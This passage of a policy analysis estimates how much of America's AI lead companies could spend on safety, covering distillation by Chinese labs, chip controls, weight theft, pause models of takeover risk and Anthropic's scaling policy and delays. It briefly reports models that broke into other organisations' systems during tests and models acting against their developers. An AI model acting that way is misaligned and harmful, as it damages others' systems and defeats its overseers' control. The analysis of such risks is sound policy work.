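Against an equally fast rival, such as another leading American company, slowing down gains no more delay than halting. Against a slower rival it gains more, because the leader keeps moving and the rival closes the gap only gradually. For example, if a rival is six months behind and moves at half the leader's normal speed, the leader can run at quarter speed for 24 months before the rival catches up. In that time the leader makes six months of normal progress and the rival makes twelve. If the leader ran at half speed, the rival would never catch up.

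These results don't hold if the follower's speed changes with the leader's. Suppose half of the follower's progress is its own, and the other half comes from the leader and shrinks in proportion as the leader slows. When the leader runs at quarter speed, the follower now runs at 62.5 percent of normal speed instead of 50 percent. It catches up after 16 months, and the leader has gained 12 months of delay, which is the same as from a halt and no longer six months more.

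The follower's speed may also take time to fall, since it can keep learning from models that are already public. If it stays at normal speed for three months after the leader halts and then drops to half speed, it closes a six-month lead in nine months rather than 12. Its speed could later rise again. If a half-speed follower obtains new chips after six months and returns to normal speed, a leader running at quarter speed loses the same six-month lead after 12 months instead of the 24 it expected.

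### What followers take from the leader

ChinaTalk calls this dependence drafting, after the cyclist who rides close behind another and keeps pace with much less effort. A follower can copy methods the leader has already proven, read its published research, buy the same training data later at a lower price, or steal its secrets. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* suggests that Chinese labs lag partly because they must wait for American companies' exclusive access to such data to end. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) add smuggled chips and the use of American models as research tools to this list. They focus most on distillation because it may matter a great deal and American companies can do something about it.

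Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, lets a follower avoid expensive experimentation. American companies now spend more than half of their computing power on techniques related to reinforcement learning, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from those that work. A follower can train on the successful solutions without generating the failed ones. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

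The known campaigns against American companies have been much larger. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee in April that Anthropic had traced over 16 million interactions from more than 24,000 accounts to three Chinese developers. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages sent by five Chinese firms over five months. Most of these came from Alibaba, whose campaign targeted software engineering and long tasks.

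These numbers don't show how much of China's progress depends on distillation, and several researchers think the effect is small. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) accepts that data from frontier models gives a new model a good start in learning to reason, but strongly disagrees that Chinese progress would slow substantially without it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds the impact of the campaigns Anthropic described very mixed. The China researcher Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese developers have made genuine innovations.

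A follower still needs chips of its own to use what it copies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, explains that the result depends on both how many model outputs a developer obtains and how much computing power it has for training. In theory, following a leader should also let developers use less of their computing power for experiments and more for final training runs. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in the accounts of two Chinese developers and found it at MiniMax but not at Z.ai. This is too little evidence to settle whether the pattern holds.

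If Beren is right, Chinese developers would keep most of their speed after an American halt and would close a six-month lead in little more than six months. The estimates that catching up would take them about a year all assume that their speed depends much more on following American companies than he thinks.

### Estimates of about a year

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted, although it puts their current lead at only four to eight months. In the simple model above, a 12-month catch-up means that China would progress at a third of its normal speed if the lead is four months, half if it is six and two thirds if it is eight. The group bases its estimate on China's use of distillation and American algorithms, but its pacing proposal doesn't include a calculation for it.

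The Institute for Progress (IFP) starts from the 16-fold American advantage in computing power, which already counts the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its R1 model, that distillation lets Chinese developers make up about 6.5 of those months. ChinaTalk and *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, both relay IFP's reasoning.

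80,000 Hours compares this gain to having four times as many chips. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to about 3.25 months. At that rate, 6.5 months corresponds to two doublings, or a factor of four.

IFP estimates that China would be 13 months behind without distillation. This is not a forecast of what would happen after a halt, but it suggests an upper limit on how long China would take to catch up. If Chinese developers used only their own work and kept improving at the frontier's usual rate, they would reach today's American level in about 13 months. If they could somehow keep gaining from distillation at the present rate, they would need 6.5 months. After a halt they could still distil existing American models but not newer ones, so the time needed would probably be between these two figures. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year is within that range.

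The conversion from chips to months is the weakest step. To match a rival with 16 times its computing power, a follower needs a 16-fold gain from better software, more chips or both. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older finding that software progress cuts the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If the follower also quadruples its chips every year, it gains 12-fold a year and needs 13 months to catch up, in line with IFP's estimate.

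But MIRI's own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 estimates that followers' software improves 16- to 60-fold a year. At those rates, the same follower would need only six to eight months to catch up. Chinese models are about that far behind, so distillation would account for little or none of their speed in catching up. However, the higher rates may already include the benefits of distillation, since many of the models were trained when stronger ones were available to copy.

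Other conversions of computing power into lead time differ just as widely. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with one to two years. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage would be worth 14 to 29 months. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expected a fivefold advantage to yield only three to six months, partly because the United States and China both divide their chips among many companies. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that existing estimates of software progress are extremely uncertain and depend on dubious statistical assumptions.

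The distillation estimate has problems too. DeepSeek had full access to R1 when it made its smaller models, whereas a company that distils Claude sees only what Anthropic lets it see. The calculation is also sensitive to the present lag. ChinaTalk concludes that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without any drafting. If its two-month adjustment for withheld American models is correct, China is about nine months behind, and IFP's 13 months would leave only four months for all forms of drafting combined. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting accounts for more than 6.5 months, so one of these figures must be wrong.

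### A follower that slows as it gets closer

A company that catches up by copying the leader has less left to copy as it gets closer. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models for this reason. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he argued that distilling Claude would help ByteDance close the gap but make it hard to get ahead.

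The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds this into a formal model. The follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount *a* each month, and diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader, closes a fixed share *δ* of whatever gap *G* remains. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks each month by

*a* + *δG*,

and starting from a gap of *G*₀ the follower catches up after

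*T* = ln(1 + *δG*₀/*a*)/*δ* months.

Gan takes the AI Futures Project's figure of one year as an input, so the model doesn't confirm it. If that figure is right and the lead is six months, diffusion must account for about 80 percent of the follower's progress at the moment of the halt. The share rises to 94 percent with a four-month lead and falls to 58 percent with an eight-month lead. Beren and Chan would presumably find the 80 and 94 percent figures far too high.

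The table applies Gan's equation to a six-month lead and compares it with a follower that runs at half speed throughout.

| Months after the halt | Follower's speed with fading diffusion | Remaining lead | Remaining lead if the follower always runs at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 3 | 67% | 3.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 6 | 45% | 1.9 months | 3.0 months |
| 9 | 30% | 0.7 months | 1.5 months |
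| 12 | 20% | 0 | 0 |

The follower needs a year to catch up in both cases, but with fading diffusion it closes most of the gap early. A leader that halts for six months has 1.9 months of its lead left rather than three. The lead grows back once the leader returns to normal speed, because the follower is now so close behind that it has too little to copy to keep up. After another six months, the lead is back up to 4.1 months.

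Staying ahead is also much easier than keeping a useful lead. In this example, a leader that slowed to a quarter of normal speed would never lose first place, because the follower's own research runs at a fifth. But its lead would shrink towards about a third of a month, which would leave it almost no time to respond if anything else went wrong.

Gan's main version adds growing computing power and AI systems that speed up research. It starts when AI fully automates software engineering, which the AI Futures Project calls the Automated Coder milestone. At full speed, the leader uses half of its computing power for capability research, but Gan calculates that it could stay ahead indefinitely by using less than one percent. At half a percent, the follower could overtake after about 20 months. These figures are so low because Gan assumes that the follower depends heavily on the leader, and nobody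 has measured that dependence directly.

In the same version, if the leader and the follower both pause but keep adding chips, the follower's catch-up time shrinks as the pause goes on. A follower that secretly resumes at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. If it resumes after a year it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months, because it has more computing power by then. A follower with as much computing power as the leader and no need to copy would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. An American company that slows down alone faces rivals much closer to this description than Chinese developers are, so it may be able to delay for less time than its lead suggests.

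### Less computing power or later releases

How the leader slows down also affects how much of its lead it loses. ChinaTalk compares limits on research inputs, such as computing power or AI-automated research, with longer release delays. It judges that the limits would use up part of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

At IFP's rate of 3.25 months per doubling, American companies that gave up half of their computing power would lose 3.25 months of their lead. If they gave up three quarters, they would lose 6.5 months, which is the whole lead on most estimates. These are one-off losses, because a company with half the chips can still improve at the usual rate from a lower level. In Gan's model, the loss keeps growing. Halving the computing power for research slows progress at a given level of capability by about 29 percent for as long as the cut lasts, so the leader loses about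 three and a half months in the first year and as much again in the second.

How much a limit on automated research would slow a company depends on how much AI has already sped up its work. METR's uncertain estimates imply that a complete ban would slow Anthropic from about twice its pace before the speedup to about 1.2 times that pace, or 60 percent of its present speed. If other American companies are in the same position, a Chinese developer still working at the pace before the speedup would not catch up with them, but one that had automated its own research in the meantime would.

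Release delays could use up much less of the lead, because followers can't distil a model that they can't use. ChinaTalk gives an example in which drafting, or learning from the leader's released models, is worth six months to followers. If American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers go about six months without new American models to learn from, and the real gap may hardly change.

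Suppose American companies are six months ahead and release nothing for six months while they continue development at normal speed. If Chinese developers also continue at normal speed, the internal American lead is still six months at the end. If they drop to half speed, it grows to nine. But the gap between public models would shrink to nothing in the first case and to three months in the second. American companies could therefore come under pressure to end the delay even though it was working.

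ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate on its own more safely than many people think. Its argument for delaying releases is the stronger part of its case, since it assumes only that followers learn less from models they can't access, which is plausible. But delaying releases does little to address what the leading companies' internal models might do.

### Defences against distillation

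American companies can also try to reduce drafting without slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, use automated filters to detect attempts to extract it, and check reasoning that users send back to the models. Anthropic also charges even for requests that its model refuses as suspected distillation. These measures might cost Anthropic about 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times.

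Early results look impressive. Anthropic says distillers now harvest 90 to 99 percent less data. OpenAI says testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 percent to less than 1 percent. These are the companies' own figures, and they don't show how much worse Chinese models will be as a result.

If the five Chinese firms had collected 90 to 99 percent fewer than their 180 million messages, they would still have had 1.8 million to 18 million, which could still be valuable. DeepSeek greatly improved its small model with 800,000 examples, although a message may be less useful than one of those examples, and matching a frontier model takes far more data.

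Distillers can also adapt. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market that resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, some of whom sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructions. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, 2026) finds that strong distillation remains difficult to stop, and argues that developers should test defences against opponents who change their methods in response. Anthropic expects that "attackers will find ways around these safeguards".

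Coding is especially hard to protect. When a model works on a customer's computer, the customer can see the files it edits and the commands it runs, even if its reasoning is hidden. A follower can record these actions, test whether the resulting program works, and train on the successful attempts. Coding is also where, in ChinaTalk's view, China has gained most from following the leaders. The defences may therefore slow Chinese developers less in coding than in other skills, even though coding matters most for the speed of later progress, since a model that codes well can help build its successor.

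Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much partial success in slowing a follower would add to its catch-up time. Halving the rate at which knowledge spreads from the leader raises that time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter instead raises it to 13.5 months.

### Changes in access to chips

Restrictions on chips slow the follower's own research. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires certain overseas data centres to get permission before renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites IFP's estimate that remote access to overseas data centres provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips provide another fifth.

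If China lost all of its rented computing power, the American computing advantage would rise from 16-fold to about 21-fold. At IFP's rate, that would add only 1.3 months to the lead. Losing the smuggled chips as well would bring the total gain to 2.8 months.

Individual developers could be set back much more than these averages suggest. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Z.ai had expected to release GLM-5.5 in November, but one source said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all overseas computing power could lengthen the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Chan told VOA that distillation defences will hurt smaller updates sooner, while the chip rules will greatly affect the large pretraining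 runs behind flagship models.

A leader that relied on these restrictions to slow down safely would depend on decisions it doesn't control. The US government will consider requests for permission case by case, and in January it approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. China has in effect blocked those imports to help its own chipmakers. But Beijing could let the chips in, and Mint reports that companies are said to have stockpiled many of them in Hong Kong. Middlemen may also find computing power to lease in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

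Over several years, US chip restrictions could make Chinese developers less dependent on foreign chips. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports expectations that the restrictions will speed up the use of Chinese chips. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether those chips can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If they can, estimates of how fast China could catch up will be too low if they assume its present dependence on foreign chips.

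### Theft, customers and staff

A rival can erase the leader's lead in a day by stealing its model's parameters, also called weights. The rival would still need enough chips to run the model and might lack the research methods behind it, but it would have a model as capable as the leader's. If this happened three months into a halt that the leader expected to last a year, the leader would no longer have a lead to spend on the remaining nine months.

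The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against other governments, so racing ahead might let China steal the most capable models soon after these companies build them. If companies slowed down and improved their security first, they might have a larger lead when they reached superhuman capability. This is a serious argument for using some of the lead now, but only if security improves faster than thieves' ability to get past it. Otherwise, the delay gives thieves more time to steal existing models.

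Slowing down can also send customers and money to rivals. 80,000 Hours puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, so winning a tenth of those two companies' business would double the Chinese companies' revenue. The extra money would matter most to developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which Mint describes as unprofitable and dependent on new releases to raise funds. ChinaTalk doubts that much of the lost American revenue would go to China. But an American company that slows down alone could still lose customers to another American company whose models are just as good.

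Researchers may leave as well. A Shanghai investor told Mint that China's engineers could move abroad for computing power if they can't get chips at home. American researchers have the same reason to leave a company that cuts back their experiments, and a competitor that hires them also gains their knowledge of the leader's methods.

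## How much safety could the spent months buy?

A company that gives up a month of its lead gets a month to make its systems safer. The value of that month depends on how much protection safety researchers can produce in it and how dangerous the company's models are at the time. Nobody has measured either. The most detailed numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and an economic model that starts from that example.

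### From 75 percent to 40

The example covers the period between the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 1.5 years and the chance that AI irreversibly takes over is 75 percent. If instead outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk, the chance falls to around 40 percent and the United States still stays ahead of China.

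These figures are judgements that the AI Futures Project offers "for the sake of example". It says that it is highly uncertain about how fast AI would improve and how hard alignment is, and it calls the remaining risk enormous. A safety case is usually a reasoned argument that a system is safe enough to run, but *Ten people on the inside* reserves the term "safety case regime" for a much stricter standard. If every developer met that standard, the overall risk would be minimal, but competitive pressure probably makes the standard unworkable.

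Extra time accounts for only part of the fall from 75 to 40 percent. A risk cap would also give companies a reason to choose safer but less efficient designs, pay for expensive monitoring, and withdraw a model they caught misbehaving. A company that took the same extra time but changed nothing else should expect a smaller benefit.

Delay can even increase the total risk if the monthly risk stays the same. The AI Futures Project translates its 40 percent into an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. At that rate, the three companies' combined risk is about 42 percent over 18 months and about 60 percent over 30 months. A year's delay therefore helps only if the companies use it to lower the monthly risk.

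### How much research a year has to hold

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could promise both a limit on danger and a limit on delay. The paper measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month that humans irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they have not lost it yet:

hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the danger of running a model for a month at the present level of capability, *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger model, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Both dangers grow as models become more capable. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so it leaves the total danger from the steps unchanged and adds to the danger from running the models. It makes the world safer only if researchers use the time to increase *S*. Each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves the hazard.

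To estimate how productive safety research is, Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the Automated Coder, with 5 percent of computing power going to safety, would produce the AI Futures Project's improvement from 75 to 40 percent. At that rate, each month of the pause would remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard, halving it every eight months. This assumption favors delay because Gan attributes to extra research time all the improvement that the AI Futures Project expects from the whole safety regime.

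The AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up, so the limit on delay is 12 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so with the delay it can take at most 30 months. The limit on hazard is 4.9 percent a month across three companies, or about 1.6 percent each.

Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from running the final model would be about 57 times that limit, so researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times. Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of it. If the lab put all its computing power into safety, it would have 20 times as much for this work as usual but would learn only 2.7 times as fast. At that rate, one halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them would take at least 17.2 months.

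The work therefore fits within 30 months, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than Gan's fitted value. Below 57 percent of that value, no plan could keep both promises. In practice productivity would have to be higher than 57 percent, because at that level the lab would have to devote everything to safety for the whole period and would never build the stronger model.

### Why a late start needs a smaller share of the chips

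A lab can do both kinds of research because its computing power keeps growing. Suppose it starts with 100 units, doubles that every six months, and at full speed would spend half on capability research. That research would use 50 units at the start and 100 units six months later. If the lab waits a year, it begins with 400 units and needs only 50 of them, or one eighth, to do the same research. Six months after that, it has 800 units and needs 100, again one eighth. It can follow its original path exactly one year late and still have seven eighths of its computing power for other work.

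Gan uses this in a plan called learn-then-replay. The lab spends the first year entirely on safety, then develops its models on the original schedule while putting all spare computing power into safety. At the fitted value for the productivity of safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent under this plan, against 75 percent at full speed. If safety research is only 69 percent as productive as the fitted value, the lowest level at which the plan keeps the hazard under the limit, the chance under the plan is 8 percent.

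Such a large improvement depends on demanding conditions. What researchers learn from the first model must fully protect every later one. If half of that knowledge lost its value along the way, the plan would need safety research to be slightly more productive than the fitted value implies. The danger must also end once the final model exists, for example because that model helps to align its successors.

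Customers receive nothing for 30 months. They lose only 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, because service resumes once development ends. A company that relies on sales to pay for its chips might not survive that long, but Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing whatever the lab does. In a less drastic version, at the fitted productivity, the lab does only safety research for 7.5 months and then gives customers 39 percent of the computing power. This leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose about half the value of services in the first two years, or 4.1 percent over five.

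The model represents the rival only as the 12-month limit. The 8 percent therefore excludes any danger from the rival's own AI, and Gan doesn't consider how the rival might respond to the delay. The hazard limit covers all three leading companies, so a company that slowed alone would reduce only its own share of the danger.

The two promises are much harder to keep with fewer months to spend. With seven months, which is closer to current estimates of the American lead over China, Gan's equations imply that the productivity of safety research must be at least 69 percent of its fitted value for any plan to work, and at least 87 percent for learn-then-replay to work. With two months, roughly what one American company might have over another, these thresholds rise to 86 and 120 percent, so learn-then-replay would fail even if safety research were as productive as Gan assumes.

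### What shorter pauses would achieve

A pause can reduce the danger considerably even if it doesn't meet the strict monthly limit. The table applies Gan's equations to pauses of different lengths. Each pause starts at the Automated Coder, and development then resumes on the original schedule. During the pause, the lab either keeps spending its usual 5 percent of computing power on safety or raises that share to 55 percent by switching all its capability research to safety.

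| Length of pause | Chance of catastrophe, usual safety effort | Chance of catastrophe, research moved to safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 6 weeks | 71% | 66% |
| 2 months | 69% | 62% |
| 4 months | 63% | 49% |
| 7 months | 54% | 32% |
| 12 months | 40% | 15% |

On these assumptions, how a company uses its researchers and chips during a pause matters as much as how long the pause lasts. A four-month pause with capability research moved to safety reduces the danger more than a seven-month pause with the usual safety effort. If safety research were only half as productive, a 12-month pause with capability research moved to safety would leave a risk of about 38 percent, close to the risk with the usual effort at full productivity.

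The six-week row does not estimate what Anthropic's delay achieves, because Gan's model starts at the Automated Coder, which nobody has announced yet, and assumes that all capability research stops.

### Spending the lead early or late

The AI Futures Project thinks months late in the process are the most valuable, because rushing is more dangerous then and the available AI systems are better at helping with alignment and governance. One of its objections to limiting capability research to a fixed share of a company's computing power is that most of the extra time would come while models were still relatively weak. It sees an advantage in instead requiring companies to use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Compared with the fixed share, that rule would allow faster progress at first and slow it more later.

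Some evidence suggests that AI can help with safety research. Fist and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked for several days on an open safety problem and improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. The result is impressive, but it covers one problem on which the researchers could score progress, and it doesn't show that AI could align a system more capable than itself.

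Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* describes a plan for a fictional developer called Magma, with three possible endpoints. Magma could hand safety research over to AI completely, join a coordinated pause among leading developers (of more than four months, for example), or willingly let a competitor overtake it. A developer aiming for the handover would use the months before it to get there safely, and would want to keep enough of its lead to do so.

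Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. In the fitted scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three of the 18 months. By then, each month of waiting means another month of running a very dangerous model, and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer. Even if the company moves its capability research to safety, a short pause that begins after month 16.7 increases the total danger.

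In Gan's calculations, a later pause does better only under some conditions, and the gain is small. If stronger AI makes safety research three times as productive by the end of the period, starting immediately is still best. If half of early knowledge loses its value instead, the best start is month 2.1, which is barely better than starting immediately. If both happen, the best start for a 12-month pause is month 9.2, which leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for an immediate start.

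This result depends heavily on how dangerous it is to run the current model during the pause. The AI Futures Project expects a company to withdraw a model that it catches acting against its developers. If the company can do that safely, a late pause is less dangerous than Gan calculates. But the company then loses the help of its best AI, which was the main reason to pause late.

Both sides are mostly considering the period after the Automated Coder. The case for spending months before then is more practical. The AI Futures Project warns that a government planning to wait for the Automated Coder might change its mind, or might recognise the milestone only after companies had passed more dangerous ones. An earlier slowdown would give regulators experience, set a precedent and give companies time to improve their security.

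A month of lead spent now may not be available later, although a leader can regain part of it if its followers depend on copying. An early slowdown also mainly postpones the Automated Coder and does less to lengthen the dangerous period after it. How much that matters depends on which capability levels are most dangerous.

Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether aggressive pacing should start today, partly because their median forecasts for the Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030. Some think starting today would clearly be good, while others expect little or no benefit. All of them support moderate pacing now as practice, and all would pace aggressively when AI reaches roughly the Automated Coder level.

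A company can follow this advice and lose little of its lead if it tests the rules on a small scale. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a requirement to use 5 to 20 percent of computing power for safety research. The better argument for saving most of the lead is that the danger is still growing, but this argument holds only if the company can recognise when to stop and is still willing to do so then.

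### If safety research achieves little

None of these benefits will last unless researchers can use the time to develop effective protections. Gan is somewhat optimistic because of Amodei's argument that researchers can learn much more from today's models, but that argument doesn't include a number regulators can rely on.

Gan also calculates what happens if safety research achieves nothing. If the rules cut capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power, development takes 12 months longer and the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models run for longer. Making companies do research with older models raises that chance by 16.8 points, because that delay comes later, when the models are most dangerous.

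A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the chance by 4.7 points, even if nobody learns anything during it. The lab has more chips when it resumes, so it passes through the later, dangerous levels more quickly. But this benefit assumes that faster progress doesn't make each step more dangerous. If it makes them much more dangerous, an early pause could do harm.

A company that promises to stay below a fixed level of danger can't say in advance how much of its lead it will need, because that depends on how productive its safety research is. Gan simulates a lab that follows such a rule, slowing down until its safety knowledge catches up. At the fitted productivity of safety research, this takes exactly the 12 months allowed. At half that productivity it takes 25 months, and at a quarter it takes 52, far longer than any estimate of the American lead.

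Some of the effort meant for safety may go into making models more capable instead. The AI Futures Project thinks regulators would find it very difficult to separate safety research from capability research, because much of the work mixes the two. It proposes that companies publish the results and most of the code from their required safety work. A company that used this computing power to improve its models would then fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might avoid using their most advanced methods in research they had to publish, which would make the safety work less relevant to their best models.

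### If the danger is smaller than 75 percent

Many forecasters put the danger much lower than the 75 percent in the AI Futures Project's example. Gan cites a group of forecasters who gave a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 percent. These estimates cover different events and periods from the 75 percent figure, so they can't directly replace it.

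If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 10 percent and nothing else in Gan's scenario changed, a 12-month pause with the usual safety effort would reduce it to about 4 percent. A two-month pause with capability research moved to safety would reduce it to about 7 percent. These would still be large reductions in the risk of catastrophe. But for someone who thinks that losing the lead to China would itself be a catastrophe, a reduction of six percentage points is much easier to outweigh than one of 35.

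Fist and colleagues doubt that current evidence can settle the question. They find the serious risks of automated AI research plausible but hard to evaluate. They say full automation might only keep progress going at its present rate, because shortages of data or computing power could hold it back. They add that a slowdown could mean less economic growth and fewer new cures for diseases.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues don't reject pacing altogether, but they aren't certain that its benefits outweigh its downsides, and they worry that governments would regulate badly. They want the government to set thresholds for severe risk now, and to consider moving resources away from the most dangerous research only if companies cross those thresholds. In the meantime, they would extend the American lead over China to allow more time for managing the risks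 and give the United States more leverage in negotiations.

This is a reasonable response to uncertainty about the level of danger, because it keeps the lead available until there is stronger evidence. But that evidence may arrive late. In Gan's scenario, the monthly hazard starts below half a percent and doesn't pass the 4.9 percent limit until month 13 of 18. A company that waited for clear signs of danger could still have most of its lead but very little time to use it.

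## How much lead have companies said or shown they would give up?

Anthropic has promised to delay dangerous models while it has a "significant lead", but its policy doesn't define that term in months. Outsiders therefore have to infer how much of its lead a company would give up for safety, and on what conditions. They can look at its written policy, its executives' statements and the delays it has accepted.

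### Anthropic's written policy

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company, whatever its rivals did, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, made some of the company's promises depend on what competitors did. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

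*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes a second reason. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a danger threshold could require Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it.

The old promise was also less binding than it sounded. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy. The company had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't keep to similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone.

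Anthropic's new promises about delay apply once it has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research. Anthropic told investors in the autumn that it might soon reach that threshold. If it has such a model and is well ahead of every competitor, it must delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

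| Anthropic's position once it has a highly capable model | What it has promised |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer has a significant lead |
| Competitors are close, with strong evidence that all of them can make strong safety arguments | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
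| A competitor is close and may lack strong protection | No promise to delay |

Since the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, Anthropic is most likely to be in the last row. The first row requires a lead over every competitor, including OpenAI and Google, so the American lead over China isn't enough.

Uncertainty about the lead weakens the promise further. The first duty applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead, and Anthropic can't see most of its rivals' internal models. A policy that erred toward caution when the lead was uncertain would require a delay unless there was clear evidence that a rival was close.

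Anthropic can still choose to pause when its *Responsible Scaling Policy* doesn't require it. The company added a statement saying so in April, and in the July version it promises to "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the listed commitments don't cover.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who carries out the policy, make the final decisions about development and deployment. The officer also interprets the policy where it is unclear, which presumably includes the word "significant". If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals would create much of the risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors'. Nobody outside the company's governance has to agree that its lead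 has become too small to justify waiting.

### What Amodei has promised

Amodei's public statements go further than the policy. In his November essay, he writes that he believes safe AI is possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't make this promise conditional on what rivals do. But thezvi says Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic would recognise that it couldn't build AI safely and then stop.

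Amodei also says that Anthropic can influence other companies' safety practices without being first, though less powerfully. If so, losing the lead wouldn't defeat the company's purpose, which is a reason to expect it to have a fairly high tolerance for losing its lead. But he considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) concludes that Anthropic won't hold back alone while competitors pass it.

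How much lead a company should give up depends partly on how careful it thinks its rivals are. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on a forum post about the delay, imagines a developer that sees an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI first and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does. Suppose the developer is certain to finish first at full speed, and a delay would raise the chance of a good outcome if it still finishes first from 80 to 82 percent. The delay is then worthwhile only if it gives rivals less than about a 9 percent chance of finishing first.

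If the developer thought its rivals were as careful as it is, it could accept any chance of being overtaken in return for those two percentage points. So two companies that agree about the danger of AI may accept very different chances of being overtaken, because they trust each other's safety work to different degrees.

### Anthropic's delays before November

Anthropic's longest known delay of a finished model was for Claude Mythos, which it kept from general release because of the model's hacking abilities. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, and that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That suggests Anthropic would accept a much larger loss of lead than the six-week delay suggests. But Anthropic delayed only the release, so it could presumably keep using the model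 for its own research.

In the August pause, Anthropic stopped training in its higher-risk environments for several weeks after its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, and the higher-risk ones could give it opportunities to take harmful actions. Training in other environments could continue, so the pause probably shortened Anthropic's lead by much less than several weeks.

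### The decisions of 30 November

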